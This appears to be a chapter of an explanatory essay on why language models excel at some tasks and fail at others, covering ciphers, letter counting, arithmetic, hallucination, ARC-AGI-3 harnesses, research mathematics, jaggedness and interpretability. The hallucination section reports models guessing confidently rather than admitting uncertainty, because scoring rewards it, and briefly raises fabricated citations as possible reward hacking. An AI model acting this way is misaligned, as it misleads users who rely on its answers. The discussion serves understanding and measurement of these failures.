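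Today's language models can give sensible advice about bears. This weakens the octopus story more than it weakens Bender and Koller's argument, because the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while a language model has trained on a great many accounts of bears, sticks and people fighting. They could still say that such a model rearranges advice without knowing what a bear is. The main question is whether the patterns among words carry enough information about the world to count as the relation Bender and Koller describe.

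Colour is a good test case because a text-only model has never seen any. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the internal numbers that language models use for colour words with a map of colours on which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. The two matched to a significant degree, so words for similar-looking colours tended to be close together inside the models. The way people write about colours reflects how the colours look, and the models had picked up some of that structure.

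It's possible to know how the colours relate to each other without knowing which one is red. Similarly, a map without labels or a compass rose shows the distances between towns but not where you are. But a few fixed points might be enough to line the map up with the world. Patel and Pavlick tested this with directions and colours in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They showed models what "left" means in a small grid made of text characters, then tested related words such as "right". Smaller models failed, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, worked out several words that the researchers hadn't taught it.

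A defender of Bender and Koller's argument can answer that a grid of characters is only more form. This answer is harder to give for current models, which have seen photographs alongside captions and so have some of the fixed points that a text-only model lacks. The argument was about training on form alone and doesn't rule out learning meaning from pictures. Bender and Koller could still ask how much the fixed points cover. Photographs can show a model which colour is red but not how heavy a suitcase feels, and the models in Xu and colleagues' study agreed with people least about movement.

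## Why do models also fail at some tasks made only of words?

Models have made bad mistakes when decoding simple ciphers, counting the letters in a word and multiplying two numbers. Each task can be done entirely in text, and a short set of rules gives the one right answer. So being made of text isn't enough to make a task easy for a model.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, trace such failures to models first learning next-token prediction (also called *autoregression*). They compare a model to the human spine, which evolved for walking on four legs and aches because we walk on two. A model that learned to predict likely text may still lean towards likely text when used for something else.

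Researchers tested GPT-4 with a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Decoding is mechanical, so it shouldn't matter whether the hidden message makes sense. The researchers took sentences from a news site, swapped some words for unexpected ones of the same length, and shuffled the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

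GPT-4 also favored likely answers on other tasks with a single right answer. It could reverse a list of words 97% of the time if the answer was a likely sentence, but only 53% of the time if it wasn't. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that it counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

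How common the task is also matters. People on online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, so it is about 60 times as common on the internet as a shift of 2. When GPT-4 was asked to decode a message written with the rare shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is how you convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, which has no particular use, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

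McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that any are impossible. They asked the models to answer straight away, knowing that letting them write out steps first would raise the scores.

### How a likely wrong answer wins

One hidden message read "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", and GPT-4 decoded "Annathon" as "Annabeth". Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the model reads the cipher imperfectly, and the letters alone give the right reading a weight of 0.6 and the wrong one a weight of 0.1. Bayes' rule, a formula for combining evidence with prior expectations, multiplies each weight by how likely that reading is as ordinary text. Dividing each result by the sum of the two gives the probability of that reading.

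| Likelihood as ordinary text | Right reading | Wrong reading | Chance of the right reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the same | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 86% |
| Wrong reading ten times likelier | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 37.5% |
| Right reading ten times likelier | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 98% |

"Annathon" belongs in the second row. If the message had said "Annabeth", it would belong in the third. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so that GPT-4 always gave its most probable answer. At that setting, the model in the second row would be wrong every time.

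A perfect decoder would give the wrong reading a score of zero, so it would never choose that reading, however likely it was as text. A better but imperfect decoder that gives the right reading 0.6 and the wrong one 0.001 would be correct 98% of the time, even if the wrong reading were ten times likelier as text. The lean towards likely text therefore matters only to the extent that the model is unsure, so it should shrink as models improve and reappear on harder problems. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model carries out this calculation, only that a good predictor of text should behave roughly as if it did.

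### Does the lean survive reasoning?

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same group repeated some of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1. o1 decoded ciphers far better than GPT-4 did, but its accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was, falling from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely.

Rare versions of common tasks were no longer much of a problem for o1. It formed acronyms from the second letters of a list of words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. Differences appeared when researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. With ciphers, it handled shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the message was a likely sentence, but did better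 with 13, the more common shift, when the message was unlikely. It also wrote more hidden reasoning for unlikely answers, and far more for the rare acronyms than for the common ones, although it got nearly all of both right.

This fits the Bayesian account fairly well. Working letter by letter makes the decoder less noisy, so popularity has less influence on the answer. But the model also predicts each written step as text, so the bias toward popular text can affect those steps too.

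Newer models have since shown related habits on different tasks. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 84.9% of the original riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, with 80.5% right compared with 50.5% of the originals.

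Memorization seems to cause much of this. Given the first 40% of a riddle, some models could continue it almost word for word. The better the models remembered a riddle, the more often they solved it, and the less often they solved its altered version. The researchers ran every model with its reasoning mode off and asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually noticed that the trick was missing. The test is therefore good evidence about quick answers from models of early 2026, but weak evidence about how those models do when they reason at length.

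Models sometimes work out the right answer but then give a more familiar one. *ReverseMath* (2026) reverses known mathematics problems, so that the old answer becomes part of the question and the model must find something else. In one case a model correctly worked out −1, rejected it on the grounds that a number of feet can't be negative, and returned to 20, the answer to the original problem. Models made this mistake less often on newer problem sets, which are less likely to have been in their training data.

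The most dramatic results come from a test with programming languages, but they are hard to interpret. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 small problems, such as counting characters or applying a shift cipher. The best models solved all 80 in Python, a very common language. In five languages invented as jokes or puzzles, the best score was nine out of 80 (11.2%), and GPT-5.4 needed error messages and several attempts to reach it.

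These programming languages are rare, but their inventors also meant them to be awkward. Whitespace, for example, consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Rarity doesn't explain the order of the scores either. The models did best in Befunge-98, which has 86 public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and worse in Brainfuck, which has 2,028. I take the test as a sign that models transfer a skill to unfamiliar languages less easily than their Python scores suggest, but I wouldn't put a number on how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity.

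### Counting letters

The question "How many r's are there in strawberry?" became famous because chatbots kept answering "two". A model receives numbers that stand for pieces of the word, rather than its ten letters. If the software splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", the model receives three numbers, and the number for "berry" doesn't show that the piece contains two r's.

This makes letter counting harder, but not impossible. The number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens, here 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a model has a limited vocabulary, so it could in principle store the letter counts for every token and add them up. Models do learn a lot about spelling. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, it spelled 99.9% correctly.

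Tokens explain less about mistakes in counting letters than people usually assume. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, asked seven models about letters in words of four to ten characters. GPT-4o, the best of the seven, counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time. The models' accuracy depended little on how the software had split the word into tokens, and more on the word's length and how many times the letter appeared. Finding a letter's position was much harder, and GPT-4o was right about 64% of the time. Tokens did matter for this task, as models did worse when the letter was inside a longer token.

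Written steps help because they turn one token into several. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out first, so it could check each letter separately, and counted one D. In the reasoning that the researchers quote, R1 drops an E while spelling, but that doesn't affect the number of D's.

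By November 2025 the leading chatbots answered the strawberry question correctly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that small changes, such as adding an extra "r" to the word or inventing a new word, could still make them answer wrongly. It also gives evidence that developers had trained recent models on that exact question. The examples of mistakes are a few screenshots collected by someone trying to make the models fail, so they show that mistakes were possible but not how common they were. A reliable solution is for the model to write and run a line of code that counts the letters.

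### Long multiplication

A model that immediately answers 351 × 373, which is 130,923, has to write the first digits first, but those digits depend on the rest of the calculation. Rounding to 350 × 370 gives 129,500, so the model can't get even the "130" right without doing most of the multiplication.

Memorising answers to arithmetic problems stops working as the numbers get longer. A large training collection might partly cover the 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, but there are about 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers. The model also does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, however long the numbers are.

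Writing out the steps spreads the work over many tokens:

- 351 × 300 = 105,300
- 351 × 70 = 24,570
- 351 × 3 = 1,053
- 105,300 + 24,570 + 1,053 = 130,923

Each line needs only a small calculation, and its result stays in the text for the next line to use. But the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will get through five steps without a mistake 95% of the time, but a hundred steps only 37% of the time. A reasoning model can catch and fix some of these mistakes by checking its work.

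If a model can use a tool to run code, it only has to write "351 * 373", and the computer multiplies exactly. Sharma and Chopra's results suggest that writing such code is now easy for the best models, which wrote correct Python for all 80 problems, including factorials and other calculations. How well a chatbot does arithmetic therefore depends on whether it writes out steps or uses a tool, and a product may do neither when the question looks simple.

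### Why models make things up

A model can't work out a stranger's birthday the way it can work out a sum, and neither can a person. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

False statements in the training text cause some hallucinations. But Kalai and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a base model would produce falsehoods even if every statement in its training text were true. They prove this by linking writing true statements to the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones.

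Any language model can double as a true-or-false judge. You look at the probability that the model gives to a statement, and count the statement as "true" if that probability is above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of plausible wrong answers. You then test the judge on a mixture that is half true statements and half randomly chosen false ones. The theorem says:

*share of the model's statements that are false ≥ 2 × the judge's error rate − two corrections*

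The first correction is the number of possible right answers divided by the number of possible wrong ones, which is tiny for questions about things like birthdays. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies, and pretraining pushes it towards zero.

For example, a model that has no information about someone's birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the judge calls every date false. Half the dates in the test are true, so the judge's error rate is 50%. By the theorem, the model must then give a wrong date at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the time, which is about the error rate of picking a date at random.

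The theory gives a rule of thumb for facts with no pattern behind them. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, though not because it forgets the facts it saw once. The idea goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. If you read 1,000 mentions of birthdays and 200 are the only mention of that person, you are still meeting new people about one time in five, so about one question in five will be about somebody you have never read about. Countries' capitals appear many times, so models rarely get them wrong.

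The rule applies only to base models. A program that used a list of known answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would be useless at predicting text. Post-training can move a model in that direction, and the researchers say it hasn't gone further because of how people score models.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing scores higher than saying "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers compare models by these scores, so they end up favouring the ones that guess.

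Some school exams discourage guessing by taking points off for wrong answers, and the researchers suggest doing the same for models and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and a blank scores zero, answering raises your average score only when you are more than 75% sure. The average gain is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at 80% and 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points at 60%.

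Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of this work, tested how a simple remedy affects models' scores. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers here are derived from the published scores.

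| Model | Right, normally | Right, with the remedy | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The remedy cut GPT-5's wrong answers by two thirds, but it would look like a step backwards if models were ranked by accuracy. When the questions stated how wrong answers would be scored, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. The models were still overconfident. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

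### How well the explanation holds up

The argument about guessing is strongest for multiple-choice tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, while on an open question guessing helps only if the model has some clue to the answer. A blind guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, and a blind guess at the title of their dissertation is almost never right.

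The definition of "fact" is another weak point. The rule about facts seen once comes from Kalai and Vempala (2024). *Innovation* (2026) points out that in their framework a fact is anything that can appear in the documents the model learns from. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia leaves out would count as a hallucination. The 2025 version instead sorts statements into valid ones and errors, but it still assumes, unrealistically, that the training text contains no errors. The researchers reply that errors in the text would only make the problem worse.

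*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that the theory also names two causes, a lack of knowledge and a reward for answering anyway, without measuring how much each contributes. Lack of knowledge can't be the only cause. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist. The models made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what the concept meant, but went wrong only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. They often had the knowledge they needed to decline, but explained the concept anyway. This looks like the tendency that McCoy and colleagues described, since in ordinary text a definition usually follows a question about what a term means.

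Current models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer, and they are not good at judging when to do so. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (October 2026) reported a multiple-choice test of eight models on Arctic science, with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. The researchers then replaced the right answer with a wrong one, leaving abstaining as the only correct choice. A model that knew the subject should have abstained much more often, but abstentions rose by only five percentage points on average. For most of these models, abstaining seems to reflect a general tendency more than the particular question.

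Training can change the habit of guessing, as the account based on rewards would predict. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving a model a moderate reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced its wrong answers without hurting its performance much, particularly in larger models. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic and English models, reports that with high-effort reasoning these models usually say so when they can't answer a factual question, while two of the three leading models in the comparison guessed almost every time. The developers were testing their own product, but the result suggests that frequent guessing isn't a fixed property of language models.

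A search engine also reduces hallucinations, because the model can look up a person's birthday instead of guessing. But if the search finds nothing, a model that learned to guess will still tend to guess. Searching also won't help it count the letters in a word the user typed.

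## Where has the rule "good at text, weak elsewhere" failed?

Models have got ciphers and letter counts wrong, even though these tasks consist entirely of text. They have also succeeded outside text, most clearly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that contain no words. The best model scored 0.5% on it in March 2026, and another scored 100% in November.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation describes its games in the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Each turn, the player presses a key or clicks on a cell, and the grid changes. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

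The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make the games unlike existing games and each other. This leaves the player with a few basic ideas, such as that objects can collide and things fall. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, so a model can't have read a guide to them.

ARC Prize tested each candidate game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished it. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarizes this as "Humans score 100%", but a typical person scores lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI's own models had done badly, so it had a motive to look for a lower human figure. But a figure well below 100% is plausible, because the scoring compares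 each player with the median person among those who finished the level.

*level score = (median person's moves ÷ player's moves)²*

If the median person needed 20 moves and a model needed 40, the model scores (20/40)², or 25%. Pressing keys until something works therefore gets a very low score, and the software stops a model that takes five times as many moves as people do. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time.

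Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that matched people on only the first level of every such game would score 6.7%. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest model score at 0.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.4% and GPT-5.4 at 0.2%, so these models seldom completed even the easy opening levels efficiently.

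### Numbers instead of pictures

People played on a screen, but the models received text. ARC Prize's documentation for programmers, *Game Schema*, specifies a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 15, each standing for a colour. A full frame is 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. OpenAI confirms that a model gets only "a text representation of each frame" and its current level.

High scores on these games are therefore no evidence that models see well, and a model could do very well on them and still misread a clock. But the rule treats the form of a task and its subject as the same thing. The form of ARC-AGI-3 is text, but its subject is shapes that move, turn and collide, in games that almost nobody has written about. People would probably find the games very hard if they had to play them from 4,096 numbers a turn.

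### The model's notes

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the second harness and the highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

Astra wrote its notes on the games in a compact notation that it made up as it went along. In a game where the player can lengthen and shorten coloured parts, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a three-step plan in which 8 and 10 are colours and the other numbers are lengths. Another note, "9−=(39,4)", gives the position of the control that shortens the part with colour 9. In a different game, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that the player's piece is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

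A line like this replaces thousands of numbers with the few that matter, and the model can then plan using the symbols. Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July, had already translated games into algebra and written equations for reflections, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports. When Astra could also run code, it wrote a small set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat, for moving patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what happened in the game.

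Astra turned an unfamiliar spatial problem into symbols and code, which models handle best. How far a task is from text therefore depends partly on whether the model can find a good way to write it down.

### What the harness contributed

The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. After each move, it discards the model's private reasoning and keeps only the reply, including any notes. The version that OpenAI examined also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, enough for at most 42 full frames. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out much of the game again on every turn.

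The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features built by the model's developer. It keeps the reasoning from one move to the next and summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. When OpenAI tried these two changes on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. ARC Prize then tested Astra with both harnesses on private games.

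| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. Better memory helped more than more reasoning did, and it was also cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% run cost about $26,000.

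TNW's headline goes too far, though. People often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, so the new model made a large difference too. The adapter also contains no hints about the games. It gives the model a memory of what it was thinking a moment ago, which human players already have.

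When people build strategies into a harness, though, the score partly reflects their work. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one such harness from Duke University, whose makers looked at three of the public games while developing it. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, so the choice of harness changes which model comes first. ARC Prize's main table, *Results*, lists one score per model without naming the harness, so GPT-5.6's 7.78% appears in the same column as GPT-6.2's 100%.

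Smaller systems have improved as well. The foundation also runs a competition for programs that work offline on limited hardware, and this year's winner scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with a downloadable Qwen model. The entry's agents test guesses about a game by making a few moves at a time. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which remain available when the context window fills up.

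The games may have become more familiar to models since March, because developers can generate and train on large numbers of similar ones. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its earlier tests. Gemini 3 used those tests' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned the code. ARC Prize also cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

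### Mathematics nobody had written

Mathematics fits the "good at text" half of the rule well, because a theorem and its proof can be written down completely and the training text contains a great deal of mathematics. Two results from autumn 2026 contradict a claim that often accompanies the rule, that a model can only repeat what it has read.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite under the "forced" equations, in which something outside the fluid pushes on it. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a particular function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Both questions were open, so the models could not have copied a proof from the web.

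Every step in a formal proof follows from fixed rules, so in a sense the models only recombined known steps, but the same is true of people who write proofs. If a proof takes 20 steps and there are 50 reasonable choices at each one, there are 50^20, or about 10^34, possible sequences, and nearly all of them fail to prove the result. Knowing the steps is therefore not enough to know which sequence works. Automatic checking helps a great deal because the system can try many sequences and discard the ones that fail.

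A test with a fixed set of problems is a better guide to how often models fail than famous successes are. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, ran such a test in October. It gave five systems 24 hours, without human help, to solve ten problems whose known solutions took at most 12 pages. The project planned to publish the human solutions nine days after testing ended, so the systems probably hadn't read them. Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them, and took points off for wrong ones.

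GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness built around Astra, solved nine for $1,888, about 50 times as much. A system built on Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, solved none.

The experts were less impressed with the writing. Only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. Seven of ProofCouncil's did, but a third of its solutions got negative average scores for exposition. A system can be very good at finding correct proofs and still explain them badly. Software that checks whether a proof is correct can't judge whether it is clear, so that still takes a reader.

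### Measuring jaggedness

Researchers call this unevenness *jaggedness*. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind define it as expert-level performance on many hard tasks combined with failure at others that most people find simple. They propose to measure it by comparing a model with people on each of a range of tasks.

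For each task, you subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores, a measure of how much people differ. The result is called a *z-score*. At 0 the model equals the average person, and at +2 it does better than about 98% of people, if the human scores follow a bell curve. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores. The researchers suggest first capping the z-scores at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result doesn't dominate the index.

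Their worked example uses the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and ARC-AGI-1, an older set of visual puzzles from the makers of the games.

| | Human average | Standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z-score | Gemini 3 Pro | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or about 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47)/2 = 0.91. The newer model is more capable, and its abilities are more even. A model that was equally bad at everything would get an index of 0, so a 0 wouldn't mean that a model is as good as people.

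The index depends heavily on which tasks go into it. If we added clock reading and Gemini 3 Pro's z-score there were −3 (an invented figure), the index would rise from 0.91 to 2.19 without any change in the model. The index also depends on which people the model is compared with. The AIME average comes from keen mathematics students and the puzzle average from a more ordinary group, so the two z-scores aren't quite comparable. Morris and colleagues present the numbers only as an illustration.

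They also note that one could measure a whole system, including its tools, instead of the model alone. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games show how different the two measurements could be.

### Four questions to ask about a task

A jaggedness profile records where a model has done well or badly, but people usually want to know what to expect on a task that nobody has tested. The foundation's technical report said in March that reasoning models can automate a field if the base model knows enough about it and the field provides an exact check on answers. Those two conditions suggest two questions to ask about an untested task, and the evidence from pictures and the games adds two more, about the form of the task and the system around the model.

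1. *Can the task be fully written down?* The games could, as grids of numbers. The feel of a cup that is starting to slip can't, or at least people rarely do it.
2. *Is it well covered in text?* Models recall common facts more reliably than rare ones. The ingredients of a task can be enough, since the games were new but mazes, rotations and code are familiar.
3. *Can software check the answers?* A check helps twice. Developers can use it to reward right answers in training, and the system can use it to catch its own mistakes while it works.
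4. *What memory and tools does the system have?* Discarding the reasoning between moves cost Astra 37 points. Running code makes long multiplication easy.

Here they are applied to three tasks that researchers have tested.

| | Solving a research problem in mathematics | Explaining the solution clearly | Answering a riddle with the trick removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully written down? | Yes | Mostly, though readers differ in what they need | Yes |
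| Well covered in text? | The methods are, the answer isn't | Yes | Yes |
| Can software check it? | Yes, if the proof is in Lean | No | Yes |
| Memory and tools? | Up to 24 hours of work | Up to 24 hours of work | A quick answer, without reasoning first |
| What we would expect | Good results | Fluent but uneven | Good results |
| What happened | GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of 10, ProofCouncil 9 | A third of ProofCouncil's solutions scored below zero | Nine models averaged 50.7% |

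The questions work for the first two tasks, which share a subject and differ mainly in whether software can check the result. They lead to the wrong prediction for Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles, such as the one about the cowboy. Lack of time to reason can't explain the models' failure, because they did far better on the original riddles under the same conditions.

The second question fails here because the text covers the original riddle well, rather than the altered one. So it helps to ask whether the text covers this exact task or a better-known one with a different answer. The same caution applies to legal questions affected by a recent change in the law and to recipes adapted for an allergy.

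The four questions also don't account for differences between models. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, a week before Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46%. The answers can help you guess which of two jobs a given system will do better, but you have to try the system to find out whether it does either well.

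## How much is known about what happens inside a model?

People have to try a model on a task to find out whether it can do it, because nobody can yet read the answer off the model's weights. This is one reason why people call language models opaque, or "black boxes". Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'* separates three problems that the word "opaque" runs together:

- *Secrecy.* The owner has the information and keeps it private.
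- *Lack of training.* The information is public, but most people don't have the skills to read it. Jiang's toy model is a short program, and it means nothing to someone who has never seen code.
- *Scale.* Even an expert with full access can't follow what the system does, because it has too many parts and they don't match the steps a person would take.

A company or a law can end secrecy, and a course can teach the skills people lack, but the problem of scale requires research. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights, for example, but reading them at one per second without stopping would take about 21,000 years, and they have no labels showing what each one does.

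A programmer chose what ordinary software does, even if the code is secret or hard for a beginner to read. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets you tip the driver because a person programmed it to. But nobody programmed a language model to complete "The capital of Burkina Faso is" with "Ouagadougou".

### What people know and what they don't

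The table compares Olmo 3, the open model from Ai2, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| | Olmo 3 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| What training rewards | Public | Public in outline |
| Architecture (how the network's parts connect) | Public | OpenAI keeps the details private |
| Weights | Anyone can download them | Only OpenAI has them |
| Training text | Public | OpenAI publishes a brief summary |
| Why the model gave a particular answer | Mostly unknown | Mostly unknown, even to OpenAI |

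The columns differ because of secrecy, and the last row is due to scale. Even a fact as basic as a model's size can be secret. When Chlapanis and colleagues compared models by size, they had to use another researcher's estimates for the closed ones.

The training goal is the part people understand best, and it can explain a good deal. Ku and colleagues compare it to aerodynamics, which limits how any bird can fly but doesn't determine how a particular bird flaps its wings. McCoy and colleagues used only the goal of next-token prediction to predict that models would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text.

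Outsiders can also learn about a closed model from its answers. The chance of rain plus the chance of wind must equal the chance of both plus the chance of at least one. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's estimates for related events systematically broke rules like this, as people's estimates do. This is a fact about GPT-4, but it doesn't show what calculation produced the estimates.

### Finding a concept inside a model

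*Interpretability* is research into what a model's internal numbers represent and do. Inside a transformer, each token becomes a long list of numbers, which changes as it passes through the network. Researchers look for a *direction*, a pattern across the list that goes with a particular concept. Here is the method with invented numbers and a list of only two entries.

1. Record the model's lists for many texts about Texas and many about California. Suppose the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 3).
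2. Subtract the second average from the first. The result, (2, −2), is the direction from California to Texas.
3. Check it on a new text. If the list is (2.5, 1.5), multiply each entry by the matching entry of the direction and add: 2.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 2 = 2. A positive result indicates Texas.
4. Change it. Take a text about Texas with the list (3, 1), subtract the direction to get (1, 3), and let the model finish its calculation. If the model now continues as though the text were about California, it was using this direction.

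The last step matters most, because a pattern can accompany a concept without affecting what the model does. Li and colleagues' test on the Othello network followed the same logic. Chlapanis and colleagues took a similar approach with two of Google's open Gemma 3 models, finding internal features that rose and fell with people's ratings of how strongly a word relates to the senses or to social life. Strengthening these features made the models list more associations of the matching kind.

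Real models are messier than the toy. A *neuron*, one of the network's small units, may respond to things that seem unrelated. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them.

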